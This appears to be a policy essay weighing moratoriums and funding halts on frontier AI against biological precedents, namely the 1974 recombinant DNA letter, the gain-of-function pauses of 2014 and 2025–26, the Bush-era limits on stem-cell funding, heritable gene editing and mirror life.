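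Suppose dangerous AI is three years away. Governments stop all progress at the frontier for two years, and companies then move twice as fast as before until they catch up. They need only a year and a half to reach the dangerous level, so it arrives after three and a half years, a delay of six months. Society also has half as long to notice that something is wrong during the last and most dangerous stage.

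The time gained in the example is worth more than six months if researchers use the two years well, because existing models would stay the same long enough to study. Larsen and colleagues similarly reply that an overhang makes a slowdown harmful only if the faster progress later outweighs the time gained earlier. They add that governments could lift the limits gradually or never lift them completely. They would also prefer to limit progress in training methods, so that fewer unused discoveries accumulate. This would reduce the jump in progress when limits are lifted, but it would restrict research as well as training runs.

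### Whom a limit would benefit

Critics suspect leading companies of supporting limits that protect them from competition, and Amodei acknowledges that people have accused Anthropic of this. His own description of pacing gives critics some grounds for suspicion, since he wrote that a coordinated plan would give frontier developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". A charter or an embedded evaluator would also burden a new company more than one worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

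Whether a moratorium benefits the leading AI companies depends on the type of limit. If governments prohibited every large training run, the companies with the best models could keep selling them, and nobody could train a better one. A ceiling on capability would help them less, because competitors could keep improving until they reached it too. The Sanders–Casar bill would stop new work at the leading companies but might leave them with the best products while the pause lasted. Governments could reduce that advantage by taxing the extra profits or requiring companies to share access to their models.

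The objection also applies to doing nothing. A few companies already dominate frontier AI because few others can afford the chips. If one of them built a superintelligence it could control, that company might have far more power than any regulation would give it.

### The surveillance that enforcement would need

Inspecting a few dozen enormous data centres would not threaten most people's privacy, but inspections would become more intrusive over time because developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computing power. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed for a given performance halves about every eight months. If that continued, a model that now takes 10^25 operations to train would take about 2 × 10^23 less than four years from now. Sixteen H100s, which a single university laboratory might own, could perform that many in a year.

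Yudkowsky's falling ceiling responds to this problem, but as the ceiling fell, inspectors would have to monitor more universities, small companies and perhaps eventually homes. To prevent this, the draft treaty would prohibit research into more efficient methods, and enforcing that rule could mean monitoring what scientists write and discuss. A supporter can reply that states already inspect laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens or nuclear material, but those inspectors look for physical substances, whereas a training algorithm can be sent by email.

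This objection is therefore much stronger against a permanent ban than against a moratorium of a year or two, during which governments could monitor only large computing clusters and leave ordinary research alone.

### Compared with a university funding halt

A frontier moratorium and a funding halt differ most in scope. The moratorium would stop the work most likely to produce dangerous systems, including work that companies pay for themselves. A funding halt would leave those companies free to continue, while stopping university projects that have little to do with frontier AI.

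A moratorium would usually apply above a measurable threshold, such as a set number of operations in a training run. The threshold is an imperfect guide to danger, but researchers can work out in advance whether a project exceeds it. A funding halt has no comparable threshold, so officials would have to judge applications one by one.

A funding halt would be much easier to enforce than a worldwide moratorium. Congress or an agency could simply stop paying, without tracking chips, imprisoning anyone or negotiating with China. A moratorium would require all three, and its critics doubt that governments can manage them. Ease of enforcement is the best argument for a halt as a first step, but it persuades only people who think the halt would achieve something by itself. On the earlier illustrative assumptions, ending American grants would leave frontier AI after ten years about three months behind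 where it would otherwise have been. The two-year stop described above would still leave a delay of six months after companies caught up, but it would hold back medicines and other benefits far more.

Neither measure has a satisfactory end condition. A spending clause would lapse after a year unless Congress renewed it, regardless of whether the danger had passed. A moratorium could last until developers passed agreed safety tests, but METR's doubts about Anthropic's methods suggest that nobody yet has good enough tests.

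The longer a moratorium lasted, the more it would have to deal with university research, because better algorithms would gradually make it possible to train dangerous models on smaller clusters. A government could then refuse grants for work that mainly reduces the computing power needed to train general-purpose models, while continuing to fund medical AI and safety research. This restriction on grants would complement a limit on companies' training runs, since without that limit companies could keep improving their algorithms with their own money and use the results at once.

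## Precedents in recombinant DNA and gain-of-function research

American agencies have previously refused to fund narrow kinds of research on safety grounds, most clearly in biology. In the 1970s, scientists agreed to stop some experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) then made safety rules a condition of its grants. Since 2012, researchers or the government have stopped some gain-of-function experiments three times.

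| Start | Who stopped the work | What stopped | How long | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 1974 | Scientists, voluntarily | Two types of recombinant DNA experiment | Seven months for most of the work | Safety rules matched to risk |
| January 2012 | Bird-flu researchers, voluntarily | Work on making H5N1 flu spread between mammals | One year | Review of new proposals |
| October 2014 | US government, as funder | Some experiments on flu, SARS and MERS viruses | Three years and two months | Review of the riskiest proposals |
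| May 2025 | US government, as funder | Experiments that make any pathogen more dangerous in listed ways | Still in force in mid-November 2026 | A lasting refusal to fund the most dangerous work |

### The 1974 letter

By 1973 biologists could attach foreign DNA to a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria pass to one another, and put it into the gut bacterium *E. coli*, which copied the foreign DNA each time it divided. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, had planned to insert DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents, but gave up the plan when colleagues warned him of the danger. Two years later other scientists were asking for plasmids to do the same kind of experiment. "I was really shocked," Berg recalled in Time's *Doomsday*.

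Biologists at a 1973 conference asked the National Academy of Sciences to consider the possible hazards of recombinant DNA, and the academy chose Berg to lead a committee. In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, published on 26 July 1974, Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues asked scientists throughout the world to defer two types of experiment. The first would give bacteria antibiotic resistance, or the ability to make toxins, that they did not already have. The second would join DNA from tumour-causing or other animal viruses to plasmids or other DNA that copies itself. They asked only that researchers think carefully before starting experiments with other animal DNA.

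The committee worried about *E. coli* because it lives in the human gut and exchanges genes with other bacteria, some of which cause disease. A laboratory strain that escaped might spread its new DNA widely. The 11 signatories wrote that their concern rested on "judgments of potential rather than demonstrated risk", and they accepted that scientists might have to postpone or abandon worthwhile work. They were asking this of themselves too, since the signatories included Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, who had helped invent the technique.

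Under the letter's terms, the stop would last until scientists had better evaluated the hazards or found adequate ways to keep the molecules from spreading. The committee asked NIH to set up a group that would run experiments on the hazards and write guidelines. It also wanted an international meeting early the next year, where scientists would reconsider the matter, although the stop would not expire automatically.

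Many scientists protested, but according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, everyone observed the moratorium. Nobody inspected laboratories to make sure, but only a few groups could do the experiments at the time, and a biologist who did one in secret would have had trouble publishing the results.

### Asilomar and the NIH guidelines

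About 150 scientists from several countries, along with some lawyers, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975. NIH and the NSF paid for the meeting. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) records an agreement that most recombinant DNA work should go ahead if researchers matched their precautions to the estimated risk.

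The conference participants described four levels of containment. At the lowest, researchers wore laboratory coats and did not eat or smoke at the bench. At the highest, they worked behind air locks and showered before leaving. Researchers were also to use bacteria and plasmids that could hardly multiply outside a laboratory, which the participants thought could make the experiments safer "by many orders of magnitude". Biologists were still developing the safest strains, so some experiments the conference allowed in principle had to wait for them.

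The list of deferred experiments changed. Scientists could now work with animal viruses and antibiotic resistance with enough containment, but work with toxin genes remained deferred. The participants added to the list experiments using DNA from highly dangerous pathogens, and cultures of more than 10 litres that could make harmful products. They expected to revise all of this because they admitted that their first estimates of risk would be "difficult and intuitive".

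NIH turned the agreement into guidelines in June 1976. The guidelines prohibited a short list of experiments and assigned the rest to levels of containment. NIH could withdraw money from grant holders who disobeyed, but the guidelines did not bind companies, although many later promised to follow them. Most of the work had stopped for seven months. Some tumour-virus experiments were delayed until the end of 1976, when NIH approved a weakened strain of *E. coli* for them, and the prohibited experiments were delayed longer.

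Scientists eventually had to do some of the deferred experiments to find out how dangerous they were. In the late 1970s, the NIH scientists Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin inserted DNA from a mouse tumour virus into *E. coli*, a type of experiment that Berg's committee had asked everyone to defer. Working under the strictest containment, they gave the bacteria to mice and found that the bacteria were far less able to infect them than the virus itself. Partly because of results like this, NIH relaxed its guidelines several times from 1978, and by the early 1980s it had exempted most recombinant DNA experiments. Berg wrote in 2008 that, as far as anyone knew, none of the many experiments since Asilomar had endangered public health.

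With hindsight the risk was small, so the stop probably prevented little harm. It was still defensible, because the committee could not have known this in 1974, and a delay of only seven months allowed time to design precautions. The guidelines hindered research more than the stop did, because they affected ordinary work for years.

The guidelines led one group racing to make human insulin to work abroad and another to change its method. Walter Gilbert's group at Harvard wanted to use human DNA, which required the strictest containment. Unable to find a suitable laboratory at home, the group flew to Porton Down, a British military research site, in 1978. The experiment failed because rat DNA had contaminated the samples. Meanwhile, scientists working with the company Genentech avoided the strictest rules by building the insulin gene from chemicals. They succeeded first, and patients could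 buy the insulin by the early 1980s.

James Watson, who had signed the letter, soon came to regret it and campaigned against the rules as a waste of time. Others thought the rules too weak. The biochemist Erwin Chargaff objected that nobody could recall a new form of life after releasing it, and that *E. coli*, which lives inside people, was the worst possible host. In July 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and MIT, imposed its own moratorium on the riskier experiments, regardless of who funded them. A panel of residents studied the evidence for several months and recommended letting the work resume under rules slightly stricter than NIH's, and the council agreed.

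The seven-month stop led to a system of review that has lasted for half a century, and the guidelines are still in force as a condition of grants. According to a comparison of old and new rules that NIH (2026) published in August, they apply to NIH-supported institutions that do this kind of research, so a university cannot avoid them by paying for one experiment with a private donation. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposed replacing them with a policy that would cover all biohazards and remove paperwork for low-risk research. NIH was still considering the draft in mid-November, according to Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of changes in research rules.

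### The bird-flu pause of 2012

The H5N1 bird-flu virus had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread between people. In 2011 two groups, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, announced that they had made versions that spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. NIH had helped pay for both projects. The researchers wanted to know which mutations to watch for in wild birds. Critics feared the virus might escape or someone might copy the method.

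In January 2012 the leading researchers announced that they would stop such experiments for 60 days. According to Yandell's *Regulating Dangerous Research*, the pause was meant to give scientists and officials time to discuss the risks. It lasted a year. When the researchers ended it, they said that laboratories in the United States, and those abroad with American funding, should wait for new US government rules on risky research. The government released two documents with these rules a month later, in February 2013. American health officials would review any proposal to make H5N1 more transmissible before funding it.

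The pause stopped new experiments but did not keep the existing results secret. *Nature* and *Science* published the two papers in full while it was in force, after an American advisory board dropped its initial opposition to full publication. The pause therefore did little for anyone mainly afraid that terrorists would copy the method. For people more worried about laboratory accidents, it meant a year without this particular work, as far as anyone could tell.

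### The funding pause of 2014

Several accidents at government laboratories in the summer of 2014 made the second worry more pressing. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention may have exposed dozens of its staff to live anthrax and had sent another laboratory a mild flu virus contaminated with H5N1. Workers also found forgotten vials of smallpox on the NIH campus. In July a group of scientists issued a statement calling for limits on creating potential pandemic pathogens, which hundreds of others later signed. A rival group, which also gathered many signatures, argued that existing precautions were enough.

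On 17 October the government stopped funding new gain-of-function projects that officials could reasonably expect to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful, or more able to spread through the air, in mammals. It asked researchers who already had public or private funding for such work to stop voluntarily. Agency heads could exempt work urgently needed for public health or national security.

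Francis Collins, then the director of NIH, said in 2017 that the pause had stopped 21 projects and that NIH had exempted 10 of them, five on flu and five on MERS. Ordinary mice do not catch MERS, so some of the MERS researchers had been adapting the virus to infect mice to test drugs and vaccines. The disease was killing people in Saudi Arabia at the time. The pause therefore delayed some useful work, though the exemptions kept many of the delays short.

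The government had said the pause would last until it adopted a new policy. NIH paid consultants to study the risks and benefits at length, and in May 2016 its advisory board concluded that only a small part of gain-of-function research needed extra oversight. The White House issued guidance in January 2017. NIH lifted the pause that December, when its parent department began sending the most worrying proposals to a panel of officials before funding them.

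Nobody has measured whether the pause made a pandemic less likely, and experts' estimates of the risk differ too widely to settle the question. In 2014 the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby of Johns Hopkins estimated that a year of such work in one laboratory had between a 1 in 10,000 and a 1 in 1,000 chance of starting a pandemic. If the pause prevented 30 laboratory-years of equally risky research, then by their estimate it removed between a 0.3% and a 3% chance of a pandemic. Fouchier replied that, with his laboratory's precautions, an accident of this kind should happen less than once in 33 billion years. If he is right, the pause did not measurably reduce the risk.

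These estimates differ far more than estimates of the risk of extinction from AI, even though virologists had real pathogens to study and records of past laboratory accidents.

What the pause covered also depended on officials' judgment. In 2016 NIH asked EcoHealth Alliance, a New York nonprofit, about its planned experiments on bat coronaviruses with the Wuhan Institute of Virology. The agency agreed that the pause did not cover them, because nobody had shown that the bat viruses infected people, but told EcoHealth to stop if an altered virus grew much faster than the original. In 2021 NIH said that EcoHealth had been slow to report an experiment in which mice given an altered virus became sicker than mice given the original. EcoHealth disputed that it had been slow. The grant began before the pause, so the pause did not push this work abroad, but the case suggests how hard it is for a funder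 in Maryland to supervise a laboratory in Wuhan.

Critics complained that the review system that followed the pause was too weak and too secretive. In its first five years the panel considered only a handful of proposals. It approved bird-flu projects by Fouchier and Kawaoka in 2018, and the public learned of this only when *Science* reported it in 2019. A later commentary, summarised by the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, called existing American restrictions "insufficient to ensure safety and security".

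The Biden administration issued rules in May 2024 that would have broadened the system to require review of more studies, partly because of COVID-19 and concern about the Wuhan experiments. Those experiments used viruses only distantly related to the one that caused the pandemic, according to Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024). The rules were narrower than an earlier proposal and never took effect.

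### The order of May 2025

On 5 May 2025, a day before the 2024 rules were due to take effect, President Trump ordered agencies to stop funding "dangerous gain-of-function research". The White House order, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), blames the Biden administration for insufficient oversight and warns of widespread deaths. It gave the White House science office 120 days to write a replacement policy, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. The replacement came on 20 July 2026, more than ten months late.

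NIH acted much faster than those writing the policy. It stopped accepting new applications for the work after 7 May. In June, it announced in its *Implementation Update* (2025) that it would end funding for such projects in countries of concern or with poor oversight, and suspend the rest. Grant holders had 12 days, until 30 June, to look for projects NIH had missed. The 2014 pause had allowed exemptions, but this time NIH refused to consider any.

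The order also covers much more than three kinds of virus. It applies to any agent if the research could have significant consequences for society, and it lists seven outcomes, such as making an agent more harmful, helping it resist drugs or changing which species it infects. Some of these changes are hard to avoid in ordinary microbiology. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025), the term "gain of function" can describe any mutation that gives an organism a new or stronger ability, and such mutations often occur naturally.

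The effects soon appeared in tuberculosis research. In July 2025 NIH suspended more than 40 awards, and the Treatment Action Group, which campaigns for research on HIV and tuberculosis, counted at least 22 on tuberculosis. A senior NIH official had told the White House that the agency might suspend another 172. Tuberculosis bacteria spread slowly and doctors can usually cure the disease, so an escaped strain is unlikely to cause a sudden pandemic. NIH also stopped some antibody research, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese report on scientists' reactions.

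Specialists at NIH's infectious-disease institute had suggested a shorter list, which left out projects that might fit the definition but that they judged not to be dangerous. OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause* reproduces a statement in which NIH called that judgement inappropriate and said that its principal deputy director had ordered the staff to submit every project for a temporary pause. Suspending projects before assessing their danger makes sense if each month of research could cause a catastrophe, but it is a poor rule if half the projects concern a curable disease.

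### The policy of July 2026

The new *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) separates work that agencies may never fund from work that they may fund after review. Agencies must refuse to fund an experiment that could seriously harm society and that aims at, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving one of the seven outcomes. If an experiment only might lead to such an outcome, a single government-wide body reviews it, and the researchers must show how they will change the experiment to avoid the prohibited result. The reviewers should normally answer within 90 days, and the funding agency then decides.

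Scientists must declare in writing whether each proposal could fall under the policy, and the review body may audit up to a quarter of the proposals declared to fall outside it. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its current grants and its eligibility for federal life sciences funding for up to five years. Universities that accept this funding must also report dangerous research that other funders pay for. The policy does not forbid that research, and it acknowledges that Congress would have to pass a law to stop such work nationwide.

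So far, the order and the policy have led mostly to suspensions rather than finished rules. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) keeps projects on hold until the agency issues its own guidance and the review body exists. Projects that only might be dangerous can then go through review. The review body was due by 18 October and the guidance by 17 November, although another passage of the policy allows 180 days. Harvard Medical School's list, with entries up to 16 November, still showed the research as paused and included no NIH guidance. By then, some laboratories had been waiting for well over a year.

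Critics disagree about whether the policy goes too far. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM) warned that it would "impede our ability as a nation to address infectious disease threats", according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. Allen Segal, ASM's chief strategy officer, would rather fund safer buildings and better training. Gigi Gronvall, a biosafety expert at Johns Hopkins, told reporters in an account carried by Huxiu that the policy was meant to have a chilling effect on all infectious-disease research.

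Lipsitch, who had argued for stricter controls for years, had cautiously welcomed the 2025 order. He was less sure about the policy, which he thought officials could apply in ways ranging "from too permissive to too restrictive", as quoted in the Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. His objection matters more than one from someone who opposed all limits, because he wants the policy to work. If scientists can't tell which experiments are allowed, some may drop safe ones, and those who are careless or ambitious may go ahead with dangerous ones.

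Senator Rand Paul supports ending the funding but does not think agencies should judge their own grants. He has repeatedly proposed an independent body to review risky projects, according to the Washington Examiner's *NIH terminates risky ‘gain of function’ research ‘effective immediately’*. The 2026 policy creates a government-wide review body, but a later president could abolish it more easily than one established by Congress.

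Privately funded research remains the largest gap in oversight. Rules for buying synthetic DNA, which researchers can use to build viruses, have the same gap. According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, the government's 2026 screening rules cover only federally funded science, and Congress would have to extend them to other research.

It is too early to know whether the stop has reduced the risk of an accident or moved work elsewhere. Its drawbacks are easier to identify than its benefits, because suspended tuberculosis projects have names and budgets, while nobody can identify a pandemic that was prevented. This difference will bias public debate against any safety measure, including an AI funding halt, and is a reason not to treat a lack of visible benefits as proof that there were none.

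### What made a funder's stop workable

These stops worked best when a few funders paid for most of the work. NIH describes itself as the world's largest public funder of biomedical research, and very few companies wanted to make bird flu more transmissible in 2014, so a researcher who lost a grant for that work could not easily find another. Genentech's success with insulin shows that researchers depend much less on public grants once a result is worth selling, and companies already dominate frontier AI.

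NIH's rules also apply to some projects it doesn't fund, because a university that wants NIH money has to supervise them too. An agency could attach similar conditions to AI grants, which might change the research professors do on campus with company money.

Researchers also need to be able to identify the experiments a pause covers. Berg's committee described two types of experiment precisely enough that a biologist could tell, before starting, whether hers was one of them. The 2014 pause named three kinds of virus and two dangerous changes, but officials still had to make difficult decisions about bat coronaviruses and mice. The 2025 order named outcomes but not organisms, and half of what NIH suspended was tuberculosis research. Most AI research is closer to the 2025 case, because a better training method can be used for almost any purpose.

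In 1974 and 2012, the scientists who did the work asked for the halt themselves. They knew which experiments mattered, and their colleagues found it harder to dismiss the danger as something outsiders had imagined. In 2014 the field was divided, but the government could still point to hundreds of scientists who wanted limits. By contrast, the White House imposed the 2025 halt, and NIH overruled the staff who knew the projects best. The researchers who signed the AI warnings have not asked for a halt to university grants either.

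The pauses of 1974 and 2014 each came with a stated way to end them. Berg's committee asked for a meeting within months and for experiments to test the hazard. In 2014 the government promised to end its pause once it had a policy, and it did, though this took more than three years. Laboratories could not plan around a pause with no fixed end date, but an automatic expiry might have restarted the work before officials had agreed on how to review it.

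A stated condition for ending a pause also works only if someone can meet it. Rowe and Martin could put a tumour virus into *E. coli*, feed the bacteria to mice and count how many became infected. The 2025 order set a 120-day deadline for a new policy but had no provision for suspended projects if officials missed it. They missed it, and the projects stayed suspended.

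## Precedents in stem cells, heritable gene editing and mirror life

Few people outside universities wanted to pay for making bird flu more transmissible, so NIH could stop most of that work by refusing to fund it. Many more people wanted research on human embryonic stem cells. The US government limited its funding of that research from 2001 to 2009, and economists have measured the effects. This is the best-documented case of displacement, in which stopped research moves to other funders, companies or countries.

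### Embryonic stem cells

Embryonic stem cells can turn into almost any type of cell in the body, so doctors hope to use them to replace damaged tissue. To obtain them, researchers destroy an embryo a few days old, usually one left over from fertility treatment. Many Americans regard this as killing a human being. In 1996 Congress added the Dickey-Wicker Amendment to the health department's spending law. It forbids using the department's money to create embryos for research or to do research that destroys embryos.

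The clause did not prevent James Thomson of the University of Wisconsin from isolating the first human embryonic stem cells in 1998. He worked in a separate laboratory without federal money. The company Geron helped pay for the research and received commercial rights to several cell types that scientists might make from his cells, which gave it some control over the results.

President Bill Clinton's lawyers concluded that the clause covered only the destruction of embryos, so the government could fund research on cells that others had already extracted. On 9 August 2001 President George W. Bush allowed this funding only for existing cell lines. A cell line is a population of cells from one embryo that keeps dividing in the laboratory. Bush said the research raised "fundamental questions about the beginnings of life and the ends of science" (quoted in Medical Xpress, 2019), but he did not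 argue that it was dangerous.

His policy was therefore only a partial halt. NIH had not yet funded any research on these cells, so scientists willing to use the old lines could get federal grants for the first time. The White House had counted more than 60 eligible lines, but only about 20 proved usable.

Researchers who wanted to work on newer stem cell lines had to keep that work apart from everything the government paid for. The Scientist's *Bush and Science at Loggerheads* reports that this required private donations and a separate laboratory with its own staff and equipment. It describes the effect on Fred Gage of the Salk Institute in San Diego, who was studying how embryonic stem cells become brain cells. "I would say that I'm limiting my effort in this field," Gage said.

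Richer institutions could afford the duplication. In 2004 Douglas Melton's group at Harvard announced 17 new cell lines, funded by the university and private foundations, and offered them to other researchers. That November, California's voters approved $3 billion in state borrowing for stem-cell research over about ten years. NIH spent about $42 million on human embryonic stem cells in 2007, so California planned to spend roughly seven times as much each year, though its programme also covered other kinds of stem cell. Several other states started smaller programmes. Some of this money might not have been provided without Bush's limits on federal funding, since California's campaigners presented their programme as a way around those limits.

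Some research also moved abroad. Shortly before Bush's decision, Roger Pedersen, a leading stem-cell scientist in San Francisco, announced that he was leaving for Cambridge, England, because he feared what American politicians would do. According to the Center for Genetics and Society's *International Policy Failures*, the European Union could not agree on conditions for funding stem-cell research and had to decide case by case. The analysis concludes that scientists can plan better under clear rules, even restrictive ones, than under vague ones.

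### What happened to American stem-cell research

To study the effect of Bush's policy, Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, looked at who built on the main discoveries. They traced every later paper that cited a core set of stem-cell papers from before the policy. They did the same for RNA interference, a way of switching genes off that biologists discovered at about the same time and that the policy did not affect. The number of American papers alone cannot show the policy's effect, because stem-cell research was new and growing everywhere.

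If American scientists' share of the later work fell in both fields, the cause was probably something general, such as the growth of science in Asia or the aftermath of the September 11 attacks, but the policy probably caused any extra fall in stem cells. Furman and colleagues found that American stem-cell research was 35–40% below the level they would have expected without the policy. Most of that shortfall came between 2001 and 2003, and American research recovered between 2004 and 2007, while the limit was still in force.

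Scientists at elite American universities recovered almost completely, but those elsewhere did not. Americans who worked with foreign partners also lost less than those who worked only with other Americans. The three economists concluded from these results and from interviews that researchers at elite universities had found other funders and that some scientists had joined colleagues in countries with looser rules. California's funding can explain little of the early recovery, because lawsuits held up most of the money until 2007.

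A shortfall of 35–40% from August 2001 to the end of 2003 amounts to about eleven months of American research. If Americans would otherwise have done a third of the world's work in the field, the world lost less than four months' worth, and any extra work in other countries would reduce that loss. Citations are a rough measure of research, and the study compared America with other countries, so growth abroad could explain part of the gap. Still, the policy lasted seven and a half years and probably delayed the field by only a few months.

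Whether that counts as failure depends on the policy's purpose. People who thought taxpayers should not pay for the destruction of embryos got what they wanted, even if a foundation in Boston paid instead. But a halt meant to prevent human extinction would not achieve its purpose if the dangerous research moved to another funder, because the danger would be the same.

Furman and colleagues expected scientists to get around a funding restriction most easily when their field is exciting, other money is available and they reject the reason for the restriction. AI meets the first two conditions far more fully than stem cells did. The third is less certain because many AI researchers accept that the danger is real, which might make them more willing to comply. But few of them have said that cutting university grants is the right response.

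The government also gave up influence over the research it refused to fund. NIH could attach safety rules to recombinant DNA grants because researchers wanted its money. Much of the work on new stem-cell lines took place outside federal grants, so the National Academies wrote voluntary guidelines for it in 2005. Halting AI grants could similarly take away an agency's best way to influence how professors work.

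The Scientist's *Stem Cell Research's Reversal of Fortune* offers supporters of restrictions some encouragement. It suggests that Bush's policy probably helped research on stem cells from sources other than embryos, which received more federal money. In 2006 and 2007 scientists learned to turn ordinary adult cells into cells much like embryonic ones. Bush deserves little credit for this, since Shinya Yamanaka did it first, in Kyoto. Still, scientists who object to one line of research may find a safer one that serves the same purpose, and a funder can pay them to look for it.

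President Barack Obama removed Bush's limit by executive order on 9 March 2009, but he could not remove the 1996 clause, so the government still could not pay for extracting new cells. In August 2010 a federal judge ruled that the clause probably forbade funding research on the cells as well, and NIH had to suspend grants for a little over two weeks until an appeals court intervened. The clause has outlasted several presidents because each Congress has renewed it.

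### Heritable gene editing

Editing the genes of an embryo, egg or sperm changes every cell of the resulting child, who can pass the changes on. By 2015 biologists could do this cheaply with CRISPR, which uses a short piece of genetic material to guide a cutting enzyme to a chosen place in the DNA. That April a team in Guangzhou reported the first attempt to edit human embryos. The team used embryos that could not have developed into babies, and the edits often missed their target.

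American and British funders reacted differently. Symons reports in *Gene editing of embryos under debate again* that NIH's director, Francis Collins, said the agency would "not fund any use of gene-editing technologies in human embryos". British funding bodies were keen to reconsider the question, and in 2016 British regulators let a London laboratory edit embryos for research provided it destroyed them within 14 days. GMWatch, which campaigns against genetic engineering, complained that while many scientists wanted a moratorium, most of the experts quoted by Britain's Science Media Centre did not.

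In October 2015 a panel of UNESCO, the United Nations body for science and culture, called for a halt to editing the human germline, the cells that carry genes to the next generation. The panel also called genome editing "one of the most promising undertakings of science", according to Genetic Literacy Project's *UNESCO bioethics panel calls for moratorium on human genome editing* (2015). It objected to changes that children would inherit, but did not seek to stop gene therapy for existing patients.

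The American, British and Chinese science academies held a summit in Washington that December. David Baltimore, who had signed the 1974 letter on recombinant DNA, led the organisers. They wanted laboratory research to continue but said it would be irresponsible to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo until scientists had dealt with the safety problems and there was "broad societal consensus" that the particular use was appropriate. The *Statement on Superintelligence* has two very similar conditions, one about safety and one about public support. Nobody said in either case who would decide when the conditions had been met.

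Acting on his own judgment, He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, edited human embryos to make them resistant to HIV. In November 2018 he announced the birth of twin girls from those embryos. Their father had the virus, but doctors already had a simple way to prevent a father from infecting his child, so the girls gained little in return for the risk. The edits also failed to reproduce the natural mutation that protects some people. A third child from the experiment was born in 2019.

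A funder's refusal could not have stopped this experiment. Chinese investigators said that He Jiankui had raised the money himself, avoided supervision and used forged ethics papers. Several American scientists knew of his plans, and one learned of the pregnancy months before the announcement. Some of them advised him not to proceed, but none warned the public. They had no obvious authority to tell, because the scientists at the 2015 summit had agreed on a norm without setting up a body to enforce it. A Chinese court sentenced He to three years in prison in December 2019.

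In March 2019, 18 scientists and ethicists from seven countries called in *Nature* for a global moratorium. They included Emmanuelle Charpentier and Feng Zhang, who had helped develop CRISPR, and Paul Berg, who had led the 1974 committee. They wanted governments to pledge not to allow births from edited embryos for a fixed period, perhaps five years. After that, a country could approve a particular use if it gave public notice, discussed the plan with other countries for about two years, and judged that its citizens broadly supported it.

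NIH supported the proposed moratorium on heritable gene editing. Jennifer Doudna, who developed CRISPR with Emmanuelle Charpentier, did not sign the proposal and preferred strict regulation. Governments never jointly adopted the moratorium, although many already prohibited heritable editing. Françoise Baylis and colleagues counted about 75 countries with such prohibitions in 2020, and China added a criminal penalty the following year.

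The United States has prohibited heritable gene editing since December 2015 through a spending clause that bars the Food and Drug Administration from considering any application for a clinical trial that would start a pregnancy with an edited embryo. Nobody can legally run such a trial without the agency's permission, so the clause binds private clinics as well as researchers with federal grants. Congress could write a similar clause for AI only if developers first needed a federal licence to train a large model.

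Voluntary restraint held fairly well despite He's experiment. By the end of 2025 nobody else had credibly reported the birth of a gene-edited child, even though many laboratories could have edited an embryo. His experiment put three children at risk, but a single laboratory that built an uncontrollable superintelligence could endanger everyone. A norm that all but one researcher obeys would therefore be far too weak for superintelligence, even though it would be good enough for many medical risks.

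Restraint was also easier because few people had a strong reason to edit an embryo, since parents who carry a genetic disease can usually have healthy children by testing embryos and choosing an unaffected one. This may be changing. In October 2025 the company Preventive announced that it had raised about $30 million to study whether heritable editing could be made safe. Earlier that year, three societies that promote cell and gene therapy had asked for a ten-year international moratorium (*Call for a 10-year moratorium on heritable human genome editing*, 2025).

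### Mirror life

Mirror life is the closest biological parallel to the AI warnings, because people who had been working towards the technology asked others not to build it. Many of life's molecules could exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand. Every known organism builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms.

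Such a bacterium might be extremely hard to stop. Immune systems recognise many germs by the shape of their molecules and might fail to notice or destroy germs with reversed molecules. The viruses and amoebae that keep ordinary bacteria in check would probably have the same difficulty. The bacterium could still grow on simple nutrients that have no left or right form, and it might spread through soil and water while infecting people, animals and crops.

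*Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues) set out this danger in *Science* in December 2024, alongside a 299-page technical report. Its 38 authors, including two Nobel laureates, wanted a prohibition on research aimed at making mirror bacteria and asked funders to state openly that they would not pay for it, as GMWatch reported. They would reconsider only if compelling evidence emerged that mirror life was not extraordinarily dangerous.

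Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota had been trying to create a mirror cell but gave up after learning about the risks, according to The Express Tribune's *'Mirror bacteria' synthesis could pose threat to humanity, experts warn*. Several of her co-authors on the warning had once had the same goal, according to a press release from JCVI, the geneticist Craig Venter's research institute. They were giving up that work and asking funders not to support it anywhere.

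The 38 scientists did not think better laboratories would solve the problem. Biologists could make a mirror bacterium depend on a nutrient found only in the laboratory, so that it would die if it escaped. But two of the scientists explained in Think Global Health that once anyone could build such a bacterium, a person with moderate training in molecular biology could remove the safeguard. Similarly, users of freely available AI models can often undo safety training by training the model a little further.

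The European Union, the United States and China all paid for mirror-life projects, some as late as 2019, according to *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026). Particle News mentions two NSF grants from that year, together worth nearly $4 million. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that, after the warning, several American funders said they would not support attempts to create mirror life or asked the biologists they fund to avoid making it easier.

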